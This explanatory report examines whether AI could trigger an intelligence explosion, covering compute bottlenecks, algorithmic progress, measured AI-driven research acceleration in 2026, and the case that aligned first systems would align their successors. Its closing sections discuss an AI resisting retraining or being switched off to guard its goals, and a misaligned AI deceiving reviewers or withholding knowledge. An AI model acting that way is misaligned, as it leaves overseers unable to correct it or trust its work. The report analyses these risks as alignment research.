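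Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Labour and chips are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much the company's useful research would grow if its stock of chips stayed fixed, assuming labour and chips are equally important at the start.

| Relationship | σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
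|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 2.58 | 4.6 times the research | 330 | No limit |
| In between | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Mild complements | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Perfect complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the third case to set out the sceptics' argument that even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That limit is still very high, since a year of progress at today's pace would take 12 days. With 1,000 times the researchers, a year would bring about ten years of progress at today's pace. So a shortage of chips for experiments rules out an explosion only if σ is well below 1. Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes for the sceptical argument, said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

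### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and companies then use 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

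The first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and chips strong substitutes. The second was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and chips perfect complements.

The estimates differ because the first measures raw computing power, while the second measures the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Suppose the price of computing power falls by 90%, wages double, and the biggest models come to use 1,000 times as much computing power. Chips are now cheaper relative to staff, and companies use far more of them per employee, so companies seem to be replacing people with chips. But an experiment nearly as large as the biggest models now costs 100 times as much, while wages have only doubled. If companies keep running these experiments anyway, people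 must be a poor replacement for the experiments.

The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates as long as r, the returns to research effort, is still above 1. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that share at about a third, which would bring all their central estimates of r below 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

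Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated chip prices another way.

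Whether small experiments can replace large ones would decide between them. If researchers can predict how a full-sized model will behave from one a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full-sized test. That alone wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of tests would still be fixed while the number of AI researchers grew. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. In the second version of the model, more efficient software wouldn't solve the problem either, because it also improves the largest models, and a test near that level would use as much computing power as before.

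Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though those results may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they produce. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but a full test would require a training run at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford.

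### Software gains that depend on scale

Past software progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips if much of that progress depended on companies getting more chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from.

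Researchers trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they raised it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

Much of the difference came from larger models. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced the LSTM, an earlier design for language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage would be about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing computing power between bigger models and more training text gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale. The remaining changes add only a 2.6-fold gain.

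Multiplied together, these make training about 3,360 times as efficient. That is nearly twelve doublings, more than ten of which come from the two changes that depend on scale.

A company that adopted the transformer and kept buying chips would have gained more from that one change every year, and might have mistaken this for a steady flow of new ideas. Without more chips, it would have made only one modest gain. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a newer kind of transformer that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary one. As computing budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays the same.

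If the stock of chips stops growing, this source of progress stops too. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that r would then be lower than estimates from recent history suggest. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r for a similar reason.

An explosion could still happen on existing chips. If AI researchers found another idea as good as the transformer, a company with a large data centre could use it at full scale straight away. Finding the idea would be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it might look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. In that case, researchers would need large experiments to recognise it, so a shortage of chips would slow its discovery.

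These figures rely on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the exact gains depend on how LSTMs would perform at far larger sizes. The study also excludes improvements made after 2023, including new ways of training models to reason.

### Data and tasks without checkable answers

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may have been a larger source of progress than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in the text used to train them. They write that, on a naive reading of their result, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

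Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most software progress came from better data, but that depends on how the data improved. Some of the gain came from using software to select the most useful web pages, and AI could take over that work. More careful selection would not, however, supply information that nobody has written down.

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. Human experts can write training examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

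A model can produce its own training data if something can reliably separate its good attempts from its bad ones. Suppose it solves a hard mathematics problem once in every 100 attempts. If it makes 10,000 attempts and a program discards the wrong answers, about 100 correct solutions remain. By training on these, the model can learn to solve such problems reliably and then move on to harder ones. The same method works for code, because a computer can run each program and test the result.

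Without the check, the model would train on 99 wrong solutions for every right one. A model learning to write plans for turning round a failing school would be in roughly that position, because the results take years, the school can try only one plan at a time, and people may disagree about whether it worked. Human graders could score the plans instead, but the model might then learn to write plans that only sound convincing. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might stop improving at tasks that lack a clean way of rating the results.

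Much of AI research has quick, clear tests, so a lack of data may be less of an obstacle to AI improving its own algorithms than to those improvements spreading to other work. This is one way narrow capabilities could advance faster than broad ones.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. AI researchers could get round the shortage by discovering methods that need far fewer examples, as Cunningham and colleagues suggested.

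### Waiting for the next model

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips and data. In Jones's equation, unlimited researchers make unlimited progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important delay. Chan and colleagues mention that repeatedly improving an existing model or making training more efficient could shorten the wait, but nobody knows how much either would help.

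Ord shows that such delays affect the shape of an explosion as well as its speed. Most mathematical models treat AI progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Suppose an AI system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per generation. If a generation lasts six months, A becomes infinite after exactly six months in the continuous version.

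In practice, a company has to build a better system before it can use that system for research. If the same rule applies once per generation, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five generations, or two and a half years. The growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite increases gives a finite total.

For capability to reach infinity by a particular date, there must be infinitely many generations before that date. On a graph, the curve would then have a vertical asymptote, which means it would rise past every possible height before that date. Ord proves that this happens if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

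- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total never exceeds 24 months, so the first condition holds. Now suppose the generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the hundredth taking 12/100 of a month. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total finite. The first 100 generations take about five years, and the first 1,000 take about seven and a half.

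Large gains in capability can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the times shrink fast enough, capability would become infinite in a finite time even if each generation added only one unit.

### Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster. Suppose computer speed had been doubling every two years. Each doubling would then make the AIs doing the research think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. As in Chalmers's example, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

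Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, because companies need that long to build and install the new machines. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, but every later doubling takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
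| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

The three-month minimum delay prevents speed from becoming infinite and eventually stops growth from accelerating. But speed still rises sixteenfold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold before AI took over. The delay is therefore a good argument against infinite growth, but a poor one against several years of progress in one year.

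Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, while improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects useful changes of this kind to run out if the model itself stays the same.

He suggests that an explosion might go through these phases:

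1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times approach their minimum, and growth settles at a new, much faster percentage rate.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

The third phase assumes that each generation improves capability by the same percentage. If the percentage rises instead, growth can keep accelerating even if every generation takes equally long. For example, capability might grow by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting level. This is faster than any exponential growth, but it has no asymptote, meaning a date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than growth with an asymptote.

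He adds that measurements over a limited period can't show which kind is happening. An r above 1 for a few years is some evidence of an explosion, but r could fall later, or generation times could stop shrinking. He therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their generations take.

### When delayed feedback becomes self-amplifying

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also models the delay before an improvement helps to produce the next. His main concern is whether small improvements lead to larger or smaller ones. He calculates a reproduction number, R, much like the number of new neutrons per neutron in Yudkowsky's reactor:

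R = strength of feedback × share that gets through ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Suppose an improvement could make researchers 3% more productive, but half of the benefit is lost in testing and deployment. If the improvement also makes further progress 1% harder, R is 1.5. This is above the threshold of 1, so improvements amplify one another. In the basic model, giving a company more chips or staff speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has started to amplify its own improvement, and the amplification could begin before anyone notices.

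The delay limits how quickly the amplification can happen, but doesn't affect whether R is above 1. However fast research goes, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. If R is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. Ord and Burtsev thus agree that more research can't fully compensate for a long cycle.

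Burtsev also expects any one approach to AI to run out of improvements. As research gets harder, R eventually falls below 1, though a major discovery could raise it again. He illustrates this with several scenarios in which each cycle takes six months and only the strength of feedback varies:

| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
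| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these scenarios are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the strength of feedback directly. In the second scenario R never rises above 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

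The scenarios also assume that companies can build hardware as fast as better software requires it. In a separate calculation, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI. If the world has eight times the computing power that human-level AI needs when the software is ready, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice what human-level AI needs, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes longer. If it has three quarters of what human-level AI needs, human-level AI is delayed too.

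In the scenario with the strongest feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in about five and a half months, because earlier generations have already made research much faster. So even if each new generation takes six months to build, the whole transition could happen between one generation and the next.

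## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

Most of the estimates so far concern what would happen once AI does all AI research. During 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of it AI was already doing, and in November METR published an outside estimate of how much faster one of them was advancing. AI could do most of the work and still barely speed up progress if the part left to people takes most of the time.

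### How much of the work AI did

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That share counts only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders put it at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code was for less valuable work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic cites it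 as work that wouldn't have been done without Claude, so it was presumably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index. It rates research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 no human is involved. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

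A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The index therefore relies on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. The jump from 1% to 26% in six months could also exaggerate the change if many tasks moved only from just below level 4 to just above it.

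The 26% also doesn't translate directly into speed. If those tasks used to take 26% of everybody's time, and AI now did them instantly but didn't help with anything else, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise.

OpenAI chose a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built one. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

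### How well AI did research by itself

AI did best where researchers had set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code run about three times as fast. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster.

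Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

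The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than people. It does show that newer models are better at avoiding some of the mistakes people make. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Debugging research was harder for AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, that is evidence against AI rapidly becoming able to replace OpenAI's researchers. It doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because a model can save people a lot of time on coding while failing the hardest problems.

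Anthropic also reports one complete research project in which agents running Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, though the agents worked for a total of 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The results didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

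### How much faster staff thought they were

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an influential 2025 study that measured productivity directly and found that AI had reduced it, so developers can believe AI is helping when it is slowing them down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

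Staff who work faster may also end up waiting for something else. At Anthropic, engineers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could review it. Anthropic now has Claude check each change too, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

A more direct approach is to ask whether new models are improving faster than they used to. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation inside the company. The main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

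According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, METR estimated that the recent pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

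Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that view. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in one Anthropic report, to about 1.9.

METR had unusually good access. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks,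 which matters most for predicting what happens next. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help other companies go faster.

Anthropic had previously found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This may be compatible with METR's estimate. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.6 times as fast, and extra staff, chips and other changes caused the rest of the increase. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position on that policy.

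### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A company can double its pace and still depend on growing supplies of staff and chips. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI's help was strong enough to keep progress accelerating without that growth. They measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

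The calculation multiplies three factors, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year |
| Index points gained when algorithms improve | 0.065 for each 1% gain in efficiency | How scores rise with training compute |
| Extra research productivity per index point | Unknown | – |

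With r at 1, the loop breaks even when a 1% gain in efficiency leads to 1% more effective research. That 1% gain adds 0.065 points to the index, so to break even, a full point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. This means Anthropic would have needed to become about 15% more productive at research just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

To estimate the unknown factor, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that AI had given engineers no clear benefit in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Self-sustaining acceleration would have required 15% a point, which would have made researchers roughly ten times as productive, so by this estimate it hadn't started yet.

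The true return was probably below 9% over that period. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, quadrupling labour makes research only about 1.6 times as productive, a return of 3% per point. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8.

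But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the entire fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It is unlikely to have done that unless it thought the models had become much more valuable. Chan and colleagues also think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

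The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite another estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, r would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so even 9% would be enough. But if companies have recently increased their research effort much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which data companies would need to publish, above all how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

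### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

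They gave their answers in 2025, before most of the evidence in this section existed.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping the models internal was to avoid helping competitors. Another was that chips are scarce, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If companies do keep these models internal, people who judge by public models will increasingly underestimate how fast AI is improving, as Mowshowitz thinks they already do.

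In a small forecasting study in August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%. Scores on the Epoch index rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so if scores start rising twice as fast, that suggests effective compute is growing about twice as fast. METR's later estimate would therefore put Anthropic well on the way to the threefold increase, with more than two years left. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

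In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Clark is one of Chan's co-authors, so these forecasts are not independent. The AI Futures Project's dates for full automation of coding, given earlier, are similar.

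### Early acceleration or a steady trend

If METR's estimate is right, AI research sped up while AI was still worse than people at many kinds of work, which supports the view that acceleration starts before human-level AI. McCandlish summarised the assessment as saying that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR had already criticised Anthropic's risk report, in its review of it, for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

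A doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion, since it only fits a year of progress into six months. Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can produce one. At 9% a point, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, which leads to a smaller one, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, progress settles at about 2.3 times its pace without AI's help. At 3% a point, it settles at only 1.2 times that pace.

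METR's central estimate is therefore more consistent with a return of around 9% than with one of 3%, although the low end of its range, 1.3, fits 3% quite well. At the low end, the change would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend with one good year. Even a lasting doubling could reflect faster progress in only a narrow range of abilities, because the index is made up of benchmarks.

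## The case that aligned first systems would make the explosion safe

When AI systems take over AI research, they will probably also take over much of the work of aligning later systems. Some researchers think this could solve the alignment problem. People would only have to align the first systems that do most of the work of building and aligning the next generation. Those systems would align their successors, which would align theirs, and so on up to superintelligence.

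The idea is as old as the phrase "intelligence explosion". Good's 1965 argument included the condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article notes that people who quote the argument almost always omit this condition. The machine has to be docile before anybody can rely on its advice, and Good's condition doesn't explain how to make it docile. Proponents today try to fill this gap by starting with machines that people can still check.

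### An induction over generations

Mathematicians often prove a claim about every whole number by induction. They show that it is true of 1, and that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. The argument about AI has the same structure:

- **Base case:** People can align AI systems near their own level, because they can still check the work.
- **Inductive step:** Each aligned generation is willing and able to align the next.
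- **Conclusion:** Every generation is aligned, including those that no person could check.

The fullest version is in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 post replying to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The post mainly argues that no system ever has to align one vastly cleverer than itself. In Chalmers's example, 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last, produce a hundredfold gain. People couldn't supervise the 49th generation, but the 48th would only have to supervise something 10% more intelligent than itself.

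How aligned the first systems must be depends on how much power they get. The post describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even if it could rule the world. Most people would fail this test, so it would be worrying if the first systems had to pass it.

The post argues that they don't. Suppose developers have agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning projects that take a human expert 12 months. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects. The new system then builds one that people can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy. The post calls this a "basin of instruction following", because systems that start out partly aligned would move towards full alignment, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

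This works only if each system can build the next one. For a 12-month agent to build a trustworthy 24-month agent, the work must be a 12-month project or divide into several. If it takes three years of work that nobody can divide up, the process stops at the first generation.

The whole argument has five premises:

1. People can align the first systems with methods that rely on human checking.
2. These systems do alignment research at least as well as people.
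3. They want their successors to share their aims.
4. They can verify that a successor does share them.
5. They get enough time and computing power to do all this.

The last four make up the inductive step, so they have to hold for every generation.

### Can people check the first systems?

Developers align current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, and a rater can't tell, for example, whether a million lines of code in an unfamiliar programming language contain a hidden security flaw.

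That example comes from Situational Awareness' *Superalignment*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. He expects people to be able to supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves, for several reasons:

- It is usually easier to judge work than to do it. Writing a research paper takes months, but an expert can tell in a couple of hours whether it is any good, although catching fraud may take longer.
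- AI assistants can help with the checking. If one of them flags line 394,894 of a program as suspicious, a person can examine that line.
- Good behaviour may carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Training a model on ratings of its English answers also improves its behaviour in French.
- The first systems may still reason in written English, which people can read.

Each of these has limits. Aschenbrenner notes that GPT-2 and even GPT-3 couldn't reliably spot bad behaviour by GPT-4, even though judging is easier than doing. He compares the supervisor of the first systems to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and the supervisor of a true superintelligence to a first-grader.

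The 2025 post relies mainly on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but didn't stop them from using contraception. The post replies that most people still want children, so that tendency has carried over fairly well to a world with contraception. This is only mildly encouraging, because people in many rich countries now have too few children to keep the population stable. Evidence from language models is more relevant. Models that learned to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming.

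Developers might not need to get alignment right on the first attempt. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that they make catching and correcting misaligned models a top priority. This approach makes the base case easier to satisfy, but still requires at least one check that a misaligned model can't pass.

### Can they do the research?

In his 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo suggested aiming to align the systems that will do safety research. In March 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, developed a similar idea into a plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI aligned just enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

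Such a system could be quite limited. It wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once, and it wouldn't need access to the open internet. It could even withhold some of its knowledge, as long as it sometimes produced something useful. Leike thought alignment research was short of talented people, and a system like this would let companies get more research done by buying more chips.

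Leike's plan depends on people recognising good research. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If people could pick out the best of a million ideas from a model, it wouldn't matter if the average idea were poor. Leike adds that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they can't safely adopt one from a human researcher either. That is true, but a human researcher with a bad proposal is seldom trying to deceive reviewers, whereas a misaligned AI might be.

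OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the aim as building a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. OpenAI promised the project 20% of its computing power, but disbanded the team in May 2024 after Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever left.

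Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because they think a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment. They argue that an AI capable of solving it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until somebody had already solved alignment. The 2025 post replies that thousands of agents, each trusted with a one-year project, might together achieve more than any genius. It adds that there is no apparent reason why running many copies of a trustworthy researcher would make them want to seize power.

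The reply works if alignment research divides into projects that a good researcher could finish in a year, but not if progress depends on an insight that no number of ordinary researchers would have. Anthropic's agents did very well on an alignment problem that people had chosen for them, which is better evidence that AI can do the smaller projects than that it can identify which projects matter.

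### Would they want successors to share their aims?

Aligned first systems are usually expected to make the explosion safe because an agent with a goal has a reason to protect it. Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and can build one of two successors. One shares this goal and would cure 100 diseases. The other is twice as capable but only wants to prove theorems, so it would cure none. The AI would better achieve its goal by building the less capable one.

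In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) expected systems that rewrite themselves to work out exactly what their goals are and to guard them carefully. He reasoned that a faster algorithm improves everything such a system does from then on, but a change that subtly alters its goals makes all its later behaviour worse by its present standards.

Omohundro also described three exceptions. A system might have a strange goal about the record of its own goals, such as making that record read zero. It might delete part of a very long list of goals to save storage space. Or it might gain by letting others see it change its goals. For example, if it really adopts the goal of punishing anyone who attacks it, even when doing so would badly harm the system itself, its enemies have a reason to leave it alone. The third exception could matter if several AI systems compete, because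 an aligned system might then have a reason to build a successor that is more vengeful than its developers would like.

Chalmers applied the same reasoning to a series of systems. If people value scientific progress, they can build AI that values it too. That AI would naturally build successors that value it, so the result should include a lot of science. He expected AI based on human brains to inherit people's basic values, including their flaws.

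But the reasoning applies equally to bad goals, so if goals do persist, it matters a great deal which ones the first systems have. Chalmers imagined a "singularity bomb", an AI whose overriding goal is to destroy the planet, and which therefore builds ever more intelligent systems with the same goal. Omohundro intended his argument as a warning, and used it to explain why even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off.

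A system that guards its goals also conflicts with the plan to catch and correct mistakes. A slightly misaligned model has the same reason to resist retraining as an aligned one has to pass on its aims. Developers who expect to make mistakes might therefore prefer first systems that don't protect their goals.

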